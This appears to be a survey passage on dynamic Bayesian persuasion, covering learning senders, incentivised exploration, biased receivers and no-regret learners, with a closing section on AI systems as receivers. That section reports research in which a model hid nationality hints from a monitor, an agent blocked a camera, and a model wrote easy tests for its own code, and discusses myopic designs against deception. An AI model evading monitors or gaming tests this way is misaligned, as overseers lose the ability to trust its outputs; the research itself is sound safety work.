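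### A sender who doesn't know the odds

In these calculations, the sender knows the prior and how actions change the situation. Wu and colleagues also consider a sender who has to learn both while receivers keep arriving. A mistaken estimate can make this sender's advice unconvincing. If the seller thinks 36% of its items are good when the true share is 1/3, it will recommend too many bad ones, and customers who know the true share will ignore its recommendations.

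Their algorithm, OP4, is pessimistic about the prior. It considers only policies that receivers would obey under every prior that fits the data so far. If the seller's data put the share of good items between 30% and 36%, the algorithm must act as if the share were 30% and recommend at most three sevenths of the bad items. It then sells 62% of the time instead of 67%, and this loss shrinks as more data come in. The algorithm is optimistic about everything else, and gives extra weight to actions whose consequences are most uncertain.

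Over T repetitions of the whole sequence, the sender's total shortfall compared with perfect knowledge grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its average shortfall per repetition falls towards zero. The proof assumes that each action is clearly best for receivers in a minimum share of cases, and that receivers know their own priors and payoffs. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) drops the second assumption and studies senders who carry over what they learned from one such process to another.

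### Hiding how the present situation arose

Wu and colleagues give receivers a fixed prior over the hidden state. But in Iyer, Xu and Zu's *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023), receivers' actions change the hidden state, so a receiver's belief depends on how much she knows about the past.

In one example, the state is 0 or 1. Each receiver chooses 0 or 1 and wants to match the state, while the sender always wants her to choose 1. If she chooses 0, the state stays the same for the next receiver with probability 0.8. If she chooses 1, the state switches with probability 0.8.

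If receivers know nothing about the past, the sender can recommend 1 every time. The state then switches often and equals 1 half of the time in the long run. Each receiver thinks the two choices are equally likely to be right, so she is willing to obey, and the sender always gets the action it wants.

Receivers who see the whole history are harder to persuade. They know the last state and the last action, so each starts with a belief of either 0.8 or 0.2 that the state is 1. At 0.8 she chooses 1 without any persuasion. At 0.2 the sender can get her to choose 1 with probability at most 0.4. Under the sender's best policy, only one receiver in five starts at 0.8, so the sender gets its way

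0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. Receivers benefit considerably from the history. They match the state 80% of the time with it, but only half of the time without it.

Iyer and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff never falls when receivers see the history with a longer delay. The payoff is lowest when receivers see the whole history and highest when they see none of it. The sender can compute its best policy in both extremes with a linear program, but computing it for the cases in between is much harder. If the delay is long enough, a simple policy that ignores the history earns the sender nearly as much as it would get if receivers saw none of the history.

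In the previous section, hiding part of the record helped the seller by making its promises easier to believe. Here the sender is already committed, and hiding the past helps it because receivers who know less are easier to persuade.

### Getting receivers to try something new

An action can also produce information for later receivers, and a patient sender may then leave receivers better off than if they decided on their own. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, describes a platform whose users each choose between two options, such as a familiar restaurant and a new one. A diner who tries the new restaurant takes a risk, and what she learns benefits everyone after her, but short-lived users don't take that benefit into account. The problem of getting them to experiment through messages alone is called *incentivised exploration*. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) credits Kremer,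 Mansour and Perry (2014) and Che and Hörner (2018) with introducing it.

Telling users everything doesn't solve the problem. Slivkins proves that if the platform publishes all past results, the chance that nobody ever tries the second option is at least the difference between the two options' expected rewards at the start, with rewards measured from 0 to 1. Suppose the first option looks better by 0.1. As results arrive, this expected lead rises and falls, but on average it stays at 0.1 until somebody switches. Users switch only when the lead is zero or less, and the lead can never exceed 1, so the average can be 0.1 only if there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever switches.

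Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give an example in which the true figure is much higher. The first option has a fixed reward r, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The second has a 0.4 chance of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays 0. Nobody knows either reward in advance. If the platform publishes everything, the first user takes the first option, and if r is above 0.4, which happens 60% of the time, nobody ever tries the second.

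If the platform instead keeps past results to itself and sends each user a private recommendation, it can ensure that the first three users try both options between them. Chakarov and colleagues adapt a method from Kremer, Mansour and Perry to do this.

1. The first user takes the first option, which has the higher expected reward. The platform learns r.
2. The platform recommends the second option to the second user if r is below 0.8, and the first option otherwise. If it recommends the second option, all she learns is that r is somewhere below 0.8, which makes it 0.4 on average. The second option is also worth 0.4 on average, so she is willing to try it. (A cutoff slightly below 0.8 would make her strictly prefer to.)
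3. The platform recommends the second option to the third user in two cases that she can't tell apart. Either the second user tried it and it paid 1, or nobody has tried it yet. The first case has probability 0.32, and following the advice then gains her 0.6 on average. The second has probability 0.2, and following the advice then costs her 0.5 on average. The gain outweighs the cost, since 0.32 × 0.6 is 0.19 and 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.10, so she follows the advice.
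4. By now the platform knows both rewards, and it recommends the better option to everyone who follows.

In the third step, the platform mixes experiments with recommendations based on what it has learned. Users accept the experiments because they don't want to miss the good advice.

| Average reward | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Each later user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform publishes everything | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
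| Platform sends recommendations | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Under the recommendations, the second and third users together get about 0.12 less than under full disclosure, and every later user gets 0.07 more, so the group is ahead once the fifth user has chosen. A platform that wanted to maximise users' discounted rewards would prefer the recommendations if its discount factor were above about 0.68, and would otherwise publish everything. The second user does no better than she would with no message, as was true of the seller's customers under its best committed policy. The seller kept the value of the information for itself, but here it goes to later users.

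*Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2018) calls this a *partition policy* because it divides the possible values of r into bands and assigns each band to a different user, who does the experiment if r falls in that band. The paper generalises the method to more than two options and proves that, in its setting, the best obedient policy has this form.

### How much experimentation users will accept

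When results are noisy, the platform needs many trials of each option, and a simpler method is available. Slivkins calls it *hidden persuasion*. With a small probability ε, the platform recommends whatever it wants the user to try. Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks best on the evidence. Let G be the second option's expected lead over the first, given everything the platform knows. Users will obey as long as

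ε < (1/3) E[G · 1{G > 0}],

where 1{G > 0} equals 1 when the second option looks better and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a third of what the user expects to gain from being told about a better second option. In the example, once the first user has revealed r, this comes to 0.08/3, so the platform can experiment on about one user in 38. The policy tailored to the example experiments on the second user 80% of the time, so the general formula is very cautious.

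Exploration is impossible if there is no chance that the evidence will favour the second option. If users were certain that the first option paid more than 0.4, no honest use of information about it could persuade the second user to try the second option, which is worth 0.4 on average. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) extended the theory to random rewards and more than two options, with experiments that adapt to earlier results. Progress can still be slow. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that, depending on the prior, losses when users must be persuaded can exceed those of an ordinary learning algorithm by an arbitrarily large constant factor.

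The method also relies on the platform knowing what its users know. Chakarov and colleagues change their example so that each user has a 50% chance of privately learning all past results. If r is 0.7, an informed user would refuse to try the second option, and the platform can't tell who is informed. If the platform may give only advice that every user would follow, it can never experiment when r is above 0.4. If it can accept refusals and sends information instead of instructions, it can still bring the average loss per user down to zero in this example, though in some other cases no policy can.

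Two other lines of work make weaker assumptions about users. In Immorlica, Mao and colleagues' *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018), the platform shows each user the results of a preselected group of earlier users instead of giving recommendations. Some groups see so little data that they try different options by chance, and later users see the combined results. Users only need to interpret real data sensibly, without working out what a recommendation implies about the platform's policy. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) replaces the requirement that the platform and its users share a known prior with the assumption that users are somewhat unsure of their place in the queue. An uncertainty of about 500 places either way is enough for roughly the 113,000th user.

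Slivkins assumes that the platform's interests are mostly aligned with those of its users, even if it is a company, but the method doesn't depend on this. The limit on ε is the same whatever the platform recommends in the persuasion cases, so a platform could use those cases to promote restaurants that pay it a fee. Users can't distinguish such a recommendation from an experiment that will help later diners.

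### An altruistic planner and a biased one

In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) compare these two motives in a single model. A product's quality is fixed as either good or bad. Each person in turn decides whether to buy the product, and wants it only if it is good. She sees all earlier choices and gets a private signal that is correct with probability q. A planner chooses this precision q for each person, and incurs a cost if q differs from a baseline p.

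The planner is much weaker than the seller in the running example. It knows no more about the product than the public does, it can't lie or select favourable evidence, and everyone can see the precision it chooses. An *altruistic* planner wants people to choose correctly, while a *biased* planner wants them to buy whether or not the product is good.

People who watch each other's choices can stop learning from them. Let b be the public belief that the product is good. If b is above q, even a bad signal leaves a person more than half sure that the product is good, so she buys regardless of her signal. Others learn nothing from her purchase, so the next person starts with the same belief and also buys. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If b is below 1 − q, a cascade of refusals starts in the same way.

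The altruistic planner's best policy depends on how sure the public is.

- When the public belief is close to 0 or 1, the planner spends nothing.
- When it is close to 1/2, the planner pays for a perfect signal, unless this is too expensive.
- In between, there may be a range in which it pays for just enough precision to make a person act on her signal.

Spending in this middle range benefits only later people, so a planner that ignored the future would never do it. Suppose that the public belief is 0.85 and the baseline precision is 0.8. Without help, the next person buys regardless of her signal and is wrong with probability 0.15. If the planner raises the precision to 0.85, she follows her signal and is still wrong with probability 0.15, but everyone after her can learn from her choice. If she buys, the public belief rises to 0.97, and if she refuses, it falls to 1/2.

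A biased planner uses the same fact for the opposite purpose. Suppose the belief is 0.75 and the baseline precision is again 0.8. The next person would follow her signal, which gives a 35% chance that she would refuse to buy. By reducing the precision to just below 0.75, the planner can make her signal too weak to change her mind. She buys, her purchase reveals nothing, and the planner can repeat this with everyone who follows. Each person's chance of a mistake rises only from 0.20 to 0.25, but if the product is bad, they all buy it and nobody finds out from the others. Arghal and colleagues prove that a biased planner does this whenever the belief is slightly below the baseline precision. When the public is rather pessimistic, the biased planner may instead pay for more precision, because an informative signal has some chance of changing public opinion.

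They then tested the model with EXAONE Deep 32B, a language model from LG AI Research. One copy acted as the planner and others as car buyers with different needs and worries. The language model also wrote the sales messages from a fact sheet for either a good car or a bad one, aiming for the precision the planner requested. To check the messages, they had a language model estimate their precision in 6,000 trials. The estimates differed from the target by only 0.025 on average.

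For most public beliefs, the language-model planner chose a precision within 10% of the theoretical optimum. When the car was bad, biased planners reduced buyers' welfare by 40 to 50% compared with no intervention, in both theory and simulation, largely by making signals less precise. Planners of both kinds did substantially worse by their own standards if they ignored how buyers learn from each other.

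The planner's instructions stated its objective as a formula, described the costs and explained that buyers watch earlier decisions, so it didn't have to discover its incentives. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly small model can plan well in this game when it is given the rules. It is weaker evidence about human buyers, since no people took part.

The simulated buyers also didn't follow Bayes' rule. They reacted too little to signals that agreed with their beliefs and too strongly to signals that contradicted them, so it took a stronger public belief to make them ignore their own signals. The policy that is optimal against Bayesian buyers performed worse against these buyers. The language-model planner did better because it kept spending at beliefs where stopping is optimal in theory, and a surprising message could still change a buyer's mind.

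## Receivers who misread or distrust the sender

Apart from the simulated car buyers, nearly all the receivers so far have known the signal structure, started from the right prior and followed Bayes' rule. Under those conditions, a message can't hurt the receiver on average. When the conditions fail, it can, although some mistakes protect her.

### The cost of a wrong belief about the seller

Suppose a customer believes that the seller recommends only good items, when it also recommends half of its bad ones. After a recommendation she is certain that the item is good, but the true probability is only 1/2. At the usual price, she buys two thirds of the time and breaks even on average, as she would if she understood the policy. Her mistake therefore leaves her no worse off than if the seller had said nothing.

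The mistake hurts her when it leads her to buy something she should refuse. Suppose delivery costs her 0.2, so she gains 0.8 from a good item and loses 1.2 from a bad one. Her action threshold is then 0.6, and she would ignore the recommendation if she knew the policy. Because she trusts the recommendation, she loses an average of 0.2 per purchase, or 0.13 per item offered.

A wrong prior can cost a buyer money even if she understands the seller's policy perfectly. Suppose she thinks that 40% of items are good, when the true share is 1/3. A seller that knows this can recommend all of its good items and two thirds of its bad ones, because her posterior after a recommendation is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 1/2, which is just enough for her to buy. The seller makes a sale 78% of the time. Only three in seven of the items it sells are good, so she loses 0.11 on average.

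An error in the other direction helps her. If she thinks that only a quarter of items are good, the seller can recommend no more than a third of the bad ones, and she gains 0.11 on average. In general, if she thinks a share m are good, with m at most 1/2, her true average gain is

(1/3)[1 − 2m/(1 − m)].

These figures assume that the seller knows the buyer's prior. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and judges each signal structure by the prior that would be worst for the sender.

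### Distorted updating

People often depart from Bayes' rule, and Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, find predictable departures in large language models too. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that concavification still gives the sender's best policy against many such receivers. They consider a receiver who acts as if she first computed the correct posterior ν and then replaced it with a distorted belief D(ν), where D can depend on her prior but not on the signal structure.

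The sender can then plot v(D(ν)) against the correct posterior ν and stretch the string over the graph as before. This works because the correct posteriors still average to the prior, no matter how the receiver updates.

An updating rule qualifies if the receiver's belief after a message depends only on the ratio of that message's probabilities in the different states. For example, a recommendation given to every good item and half of the bad ones must affect her belief exactly as much as one given to half of the good items and a quarter of the bad ones.

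One rule that qualifies is *linear underreaction*, in which the receiver moves only a share r of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

D(ν) = (1 − r)μ₀ + rν.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the receiver's action threshold is q, she acts only once the correct posterior reaches μ₀ + (q − μ₀)/r. For the seller's customer, the correct posterior must reach 1/3 + 1/(6r).

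| Share of the way she moves (r) | Bad items the seller can recommend | Chance of a sale | Customer's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 0.25 | no message persuades her | 0 | 0 |

Moderate underreaction helps the customer because it forces the seller to be more accurate. But if r is below 1/4, even proof that the item is good wouldn't raise her belief to 1/2, so she misses every good item. Pan and colleagues find that a receiver who underreacts never does worse on average than with no message. If her muted belief is enough to change her action, the correct posterior lies further in the same direction and supports the change more strongly.

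A bias in favour of the product has the opposite effect. Suppose the customer's belief ends up a quarter of the way from the correct posterior towards certainty that the item is good. After an empty message, she then believes the item is good with probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the seller can recommend everything, and she loses 1/3 on average. De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern in a model where quality varies continuously, with a bias in the product's favour lowering the customer's true payoff and a bias against it able to raise that payoff as far as the full-information level.

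Linear underreaction never benefits a sender that cares only about the receiver's action, but it may benefit one that also cares about the state. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, an employee, Abe, gathers evidence for a manager, who can assign a new venture to Abe or his colleague Bob, or drop it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. If Abe runs it, he gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. The manager prefers Bob if she is more than 80% sure that the venture is good, so Abe has to keep her belief from rising above 80%. With a Bayesian manager, Abe does best by raising her belief to exactly 80% with probability 5/8 and otherwise showing that the venture is bad, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.25. If she moves only 90% of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, he can give her more accurate evidence without losing the job to Bob, and his expected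 payoff rises to 0.30.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that this reversal is general. If two different rules each distort the correct posterior in a one-to-one way, neither is better for the sender in every persuasion problem.

Their method doesn't cover *correlation neglect*, in which a receiver treats copies of the same evidence as independent. Suppose the seller recommends all its good items and 90% of its bad ones, and publishes each recommendation through seven channels that always agree. A customer who thinks the channels are independent multiplies her odds that the item is good by 1/0.9 seven times, raising them from 1:2 to just over 1:1. She buys 93% of the time and loses 0.27 on average. With enough channels, the seller can sell almost every item, good or bad.

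### Learning how customers react

The seller may not know how much its customers underreact. Pan and colleagues study a sender that has to infer r from what receivers do, and they assume that r is the same in every period. The seller loses only a few sales if it recommends slightly too few bad items, but customers ignore its recommendations altogether if it recommends slightly too many. It should therefore start by recommending few bad items and raise the share in small steps until a customer refuses, then go back to the last share that worked and continue with much smaller steps.

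Over T periods, the sender's total loss compared with knowing r from the start grows only in proportion to log log T, and no method can do better. As T goes from a million to a trillion, log log T rises from 2.6 to 3.3. Customers therefore get little lasting protection from a patient sender's initial ignorance of their bias.

### Splitting one disclosure into several

A Bayesian receiver reaches the same belief whether two messages arrive together or one after the other, so if she acts only after the last message, the sender can't gain by disclosing in steps. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, examines which other receivers have this property.

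He begins with a common rule from David Grether's work on belief updating. For the seller's customer, it is

posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the message for a good item divided by its probability for a bad one. Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. A customer with a below 1 neglects the base rate, while one with b above 1 overreacts to messages.

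A customer with a = 1/2 and b = 1 is as easy to mislead with a single message as one with a = 1 and b = 2. With either customer, the seller can recommend 71% of its bad items and sells 80% of the time, and the customer loses 0.14 on average.

The two customers respond differently if the seller sends an empty message first. The customer who overreacts keeps her odds at 1/2, because a message with a likelihood ratio of 1 has no effect on her. The customer who neglects the base rate takes the square root of her odds, which raises them to 0.71. She takes the square root again when the real message arrives, so she in effect starts from odds of 0.84, and the seller can now recommend 84% of its bad items. It sells 89% of the time, and she loses 0.23. Each further empty message moves her odds closer to 1, so with enough of them the seller can sell nearly every item. Kobayashi thinks this limit may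 be unnatural in some settings and suggests capping the number of steps or choosing a different rule.

An updating rule is *divisible* if the receiver reaches the same belief from several messages whether she processes them together or one at a time. Kobayashi proves that the timing of disclosure makes no difference to the sender in all persuasion problems if and only if the receiver's rule is divisible. The proof assumes some regularity and that a message fully revealing the state leads to a belief that doesn't depend on the prior. Rules with a = 1 are divisible for every b, so the sender may have no reason to split its messages even when the receiver is badly biased.

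Linear underreaction violates the assumption about fully revealing messages, but Kobayashi shows in a separate theorem that splitting information across messages still helps the sender in some problems. The seller benefits, for example, when r is 1/2. With a single message, the seller recommends a quarter of its bad items and sells half of the time. A warning then proves that the item is bad, but the customer still thinks there is a 1/6 chance that it is good. Before she decides, the seller can announce a second test that every good item would pass and that one in 25 bad items passes by chance. A pass raises her belief that the item is good to exactly 1/2, and she buys. Total sales rise from 50% to 52%, and all the extra sales are of bad items.

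Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that in many settings the sender gains by disclosing information sequentially to non-Bayesian receivers. Ordinary concavification no longer gives the sender's best payoff in these cases, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

### Customers who suspect that the messages mean nothing

Receivers can also err by distrusting a sender that keeps its word. In Ko's *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), the seller commits to a fixed signal structure and announces it truthfully. Short-lived customers initially believe the announcement, but they have in mind the alternative explanation that the seller recommends the same share of items at random.

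Each customer sees all past messages, purchases and payoffs. She computes the *Bayes factor*, the probability of this history under random recommendations divided by its probability under the announced policy. If the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold K, she concludes that recommendations are random and ignores them.

Suppose the seller uses its best one-period policy, so that it recommends two thirds of its items.

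- A recommended item turns out to be good with probability 1/3 under the announced policy and 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 under random recommendations. This outcome multiplies the Bayes factor by 2/3.
- A recommended item turns out to be bad with probability 1/3 under the announced policy and 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 under random recommendations. This outcome multiplies the Bayes factor by 4/3.
- A warning leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, because both explanations predict equally many warnings and nobody buys the item to find out its quality.

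Once customers stop listening, they never start again. They no longer buy anything, so they see no more evidence that could restore their trust.

If K is below 4/3, trust ends if the first item sold is bad, which happens half of the time. The seller may also lose trust after a better start. Its long-run sales therefore average less than half of 2/3 per period, so a patient seller does better with full disclosure, which earns it 1/3 per period. Full disclosure does not risk this loss of trust, since every item sold is good and lowers the Bayes factor.

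For other thresholds K, trust breaks down with a probability between 3/(4K) and 1/K. Half of purchases multiply the Bayes factor by 2/3 and half by 4/3, so on average it doesn't change. It starts at 1 and goes to zero in the long run if trust survives. The probability that trust breaks down, multiplied by the average Bayes factor at that moment, must therefore equal 1, and the factor at that moment is between K and 4K/3. These bounds imply that a very patient seller prefers full disclosure to its one-period policy if K is below 1.5, and prefers the one-period policy if K is above 2.

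In simulations of Ko's own example, which has a prior of 0.3, the switch occurs between 1.6 and 1.7. With K at 1.39, customers still trusted the seller after 200 periods in only about 32% of simulated histories. The simulations also covered policies between the two extremes, in which the seller marks some good items with a special message that bad items can never get and makes fewer ordinary recommendations. The best of these policies gets closer to full disclosure as the threshold falls.

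The sender can still achieve the one-period optimum with suspicious receivers in two other situations. In the first, receivers learn the state whatever they do, as customers would if they could also find out the quality of items they hadn't bought. Their distrust is then temporary because they keep getting evidence, which eventually favours the announced policy. A sufficiently patient sender can ignore the early losses.

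In the second, receivers learn nothing about the state by taking the action the sender wants. Ko's example is a traffic authority that puts up signs warning of speed checks, including on some roads where there are none. Drivers who see a sign slow down and never learn whether it was true. Drivers speed where there is no sign, and they are never caught because the best policy puts a sign on every road with a check. Drivers therefore never see evidence against the authority, unlike the seller's customers, who discover each bad item by buying it. The authority can use its one-period policy however patient it is.

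Mistaken suspicion can benefit customers. Under the seller's one-period policy, they gain nothing on average, whether or not they trust the seller. They gain 1/3 each if they are suspicious enough to make a patient seller choose full disclosure, which happens only if their threshold is low.

### Receivers who learn from experience

A receiver who has no prior and doesn't know the signal structure may simply do what has worked after similar messages. A short-lived receiver doesn't have time to learn this way alone, but receivers who all consult the same record of past results act together like a single learner.

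Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, analyse such receivers with two measures of how well they learn. Let sₜ be the message in period t, aₜ the receiver's action, ωₜ the state and u her payoff. Her *regret* over T periods is

max E Σ [u(ωₜ, d(sₜ)) − u(ωₜ, aₜ)],

where the maximum is over all fixed rules d that assign an action to each message. It measures how much more she could have earned by following the best such rule throughout. *Swap regret* has the same formula with d(sₜ, aₜ) in place of d(sₜ). The alternative rule can then also depend on the action she took, as in "whenever I refused after a recommendation, I should have bought". A learning method has *no regret*, or no swap regret, if the corresponding total divided by T goes to zero whatever the sender does.

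Against a no-regret learner, the sender can get close to its commitment payoff without any commitment. The seller can do this by always recommending slightly less than half of its bad items. Customers then gain on average from buying recommended items, so a customer who seldom bought them would build up regret. Best and Quigley's customers, who see the full record, are harder to persuade because they consider both past results, as a learner does, and whether the seller has a reason to be accurate today.

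A receiver who learns with no swap regret also limits the sender's payoff. Lin and Chen prove that the sender's average payoff over T rounds can exceed the commitment payoff by at most an amount proportional to the receiver's swap regret divided by T, even if the sender knows the learning method and changes its policy over time. The proof treats the action the receiver is inclined to take as part of the message. If she has little swap regret, she responds almost optimally to this combined message, and no signal structure can give the sender more than the commitment payoff against a receiver who responds optimally. With existing learning methods, the possible excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The limit can fail if the receiver has private information.

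Many popular methods have no regret but don't guarantee low swap regret. Some are *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total record in past rounds with the same message. One example is multiplicative weights, a standard method that shifts probability towards actions with better records.

A mean-based customer who can only buy or refuse is still safe from exploitation beyond the ceiling. With two actions, the customer can only swap buying for refusing or refusing for buying. Each swap gains exactly as much as always taking the action swapped to, so low regret after each message implies low swap regret. For example, the seller could be honest for the first half of the periods and recommend everything in the second half. Buying after a recommendation produces gains in the first half, and losses in the second half cancel them just as the game ends. The seller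 makes a sale in a third of the early periods and all of the later ones, which averages 2/3, the commitment payoff. If the learner is a series of short-lived customers, however, the early ones gain 1/3 each and the later ones lose 1/3 each.

When the receiver has three actions, the sender can do much better. In a version of Lin and Chen's example, a price is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and only the sender knows which. A trader can buy, sell or stay out. Buying earns her 1 if the price rises and loses 1 if it falls. Selling earns her a tiny amount if the price falls and loses 1 if it rises. The sender gets 2 if the trader stays out on a rising day, −2 if she stays out on a falling day, and nothing if she trades. A Bayesian trader stays out only if she thinks a rise is no more likely than a fall, so the sender's commitment payoff is zero.

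Against a mean-based trader, the sender shows a blue light on falling days and a red light on rising days for the first half of the game. The trader learns to sell on blue and buy on red, and the sender then reverses the colours.

- After a blue light, the price now rises. Selling soon loses its tiny accumulated profit. Buying would earn 1 each time, but its total record after blue is still negative from the first half and stays so until the end. The trader therefore stays out, and the sender gets 2.
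- After a red light, the price now falls. Buying still has a positive total from the first half, so the trader keeps buying and loses 1 each time. The sender gets nothing.

The sender gets a payoff of 2 in about a quarter of all periods, for an average of 1/2 instead of zero. The trader has almost no regret, because no fixed response to the two colours would have earned her noticeably more over the whole game. But her swap regret is large, because if she had bought on the blue days when she stayed out, she would have earned a payoff of 1 in a quarter of all periods.

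Small errors by the receiver are much less dangerous than a learning method the sender can anticipate. Lin and Chen show that if a receiver's choices are always close to optimal for the information she has, the sender's best payoff stays close to the commitment payoff. Their earlier paper, *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023), reached the same conclusion under a stronger assumption. The trader's choices are far from optimal in the second half, but this doesn't show in her total record because old results count as much as new ones.

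## Which AI systems fit the model of a short-lived receiver

The theory describes a receiver by its payoffs, its beliefs and its horizon, so the receiver could be software. Suppose the seller's customers let a language model choose for them. For each item, a program restarts the model, gives it the seller's message, and buys if the model answers "buy". The payoffs and the share of good items stay the same.

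An AI system resembles a short-lived receiver if it starts each call with no memory of earlier ones, if its training rewards only the current step or episode, or if it receives one subtask of a larger job. The sender could be a user or operator who writes the prompt, a planning agent that decides what text each call receives, or a designer who selects the data the system may see. Any of these senders can remain active across thousands of calls and pursue a goal that depends on their combined result.

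Very little published work applies dynamic persuasion directly to AI receivers. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) only proposes treating people as senders and AI systems as receivers. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a small model sends signals that help a larger one with maths and coding problems. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes an AI the sender and a person the receiver. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) comes closer, since it tests language models as receivers in both static and dynamic settings. Arghal and colleagues' planner faced a series of language models, but these stood in for human car buyers. Applying the theory to AI receivers is therefore mostly inference, and its reliability depends on how well the theory's assumptions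 match the software.

### Short memory and short horizon

The theory requires a receiver that ignores future payoffs. Starting a model afresh removes its memory, but it can still care about the future. For example, a model instructed to keep a company's costs low over the year might buy a doubtful item today in return for a discount next month, even though a different call to the model will place next month's order.

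Training on short tasks doesn't guarantee a short horizon. Suppose a developer rewards many copies of a purchasing model only for their current purchase, but every few weeks replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This favours copies whose purchases today lead to better offers tomorrow. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post on AI safety, cites Krueger and colleagues as showing that giving future rewards no weight is not enough to remove such incentives. If a system becomes far-sighted, Gan and colleagues' results for far-sighted receivers apply instead. The sender can then threaten to withhold advice, but may also have to reward the system later for what it gives up now.

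The post proposes LCDT, a design that would make an agent short-sighted in one way. Like an ordinary causal decision-maker, an LCDT agent chooses the action with the best expected consequences, but it assumes that its action can't affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. The aim is to prevent deception, in which an agent behaves well under supervision so that it can misbehave later. An LCDT agent sees no point in waiting, because it assumes that its behaviour won't change what the supervisor does. It therefore misbehaves at once, when the supervisor can catch it.

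This assumption also makes the agent a good match for the short-lived receiver. If the seller promises better items next month in return for a purchase today, an LCDT agent treats the seller's future choice as fixed, so it ignores the promise. But the seller's messages still affect the agent's beliefs, because LCDT only cuts the links from the agent's action to other agents' decisions. Cutting those links removes a motive for the agent to deceive others, but doesn't protect it from being deceived.

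An LCDT agent fits the model imperfectly, because it can still pursue a distant goal if reaching it doesn't depend on another agent's decision. It also needs a model of the world that labels agents correctly. If the seller's automated pricing program isn't labelled as an agent, the LCDT agent will respond to the program's promises. The design also limits what the agent can do. It sees no point in asking a person to open a door, and if its reward depends on a person's judgement, all actions look equally good to it. A commenter on the post objects that the agent's predictions can become incoherent. For example, after burning someone's kite, it would still have to expect that person to fly the kite. A defender accepts this and replies that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, which need not be an aligned one.

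### Foresight that comes from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the training horizon short but put foresight into the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its current and future rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the current step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

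A receiver of this kind counts later costs to the extent that its overseer foresees them. In the example where each purchase costs later customers 0.6, an overseer could subtract 0.6 from the model's reward for each purchase. The model would then be as hard to persuade as a single customer who bore the later costs herself. This protection disappears if the seller convinces the overseer that purchases do no later harm. A patient sender therefore has a reason to persuade the overseer as well as the model.

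In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model acts as both sender and receiver. It rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. In their synthetic data, nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed these hints. The model did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

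The hints returned when the researchers based the approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summaries. The summary writer learned which tone moved the frozen model in which direction. Both steps served the same reward here, so the hints didn't work against the decision-maker's objective. But a sender with opposed interests could search in the same way, because it can test messages on a frozen model any number of times without the model learning from the attempts.

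Developers can vary an agent's horizon. In a simple grid world, an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera, and it was more likely to do so when the researchers optimised it over more steps. In another experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to write easy tests for its own code, while MONA, which uses a short horizon, produced better programs. But MONA can reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, when developers were increasingly training language models over many steps. AI agents in general therefore can't be assumed to have short horizons.

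### Who sets the payoff

In the theory, the seller can change the customer's beliefs but not her payoffs. A language model takes its objective partly from the text in its context, and the sender may have written some of that text. Suppose the sender claims that every missed purchase costs the company 0.5, and the purchasing model adopts that figure. Its threshold for buying falls from 1/2 to 1/4, which is below the prior of 1/3, so it buys everything. If the claim is false, the company loses 1/3 per item on average.

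The 2/3 limit on the seller's sales therefore holds only if the seller can't change the model's goal. An agent with one narrow subtask and instructions that the seller can't edit comes closest to meeting this condition.

### How much the model knows about its context

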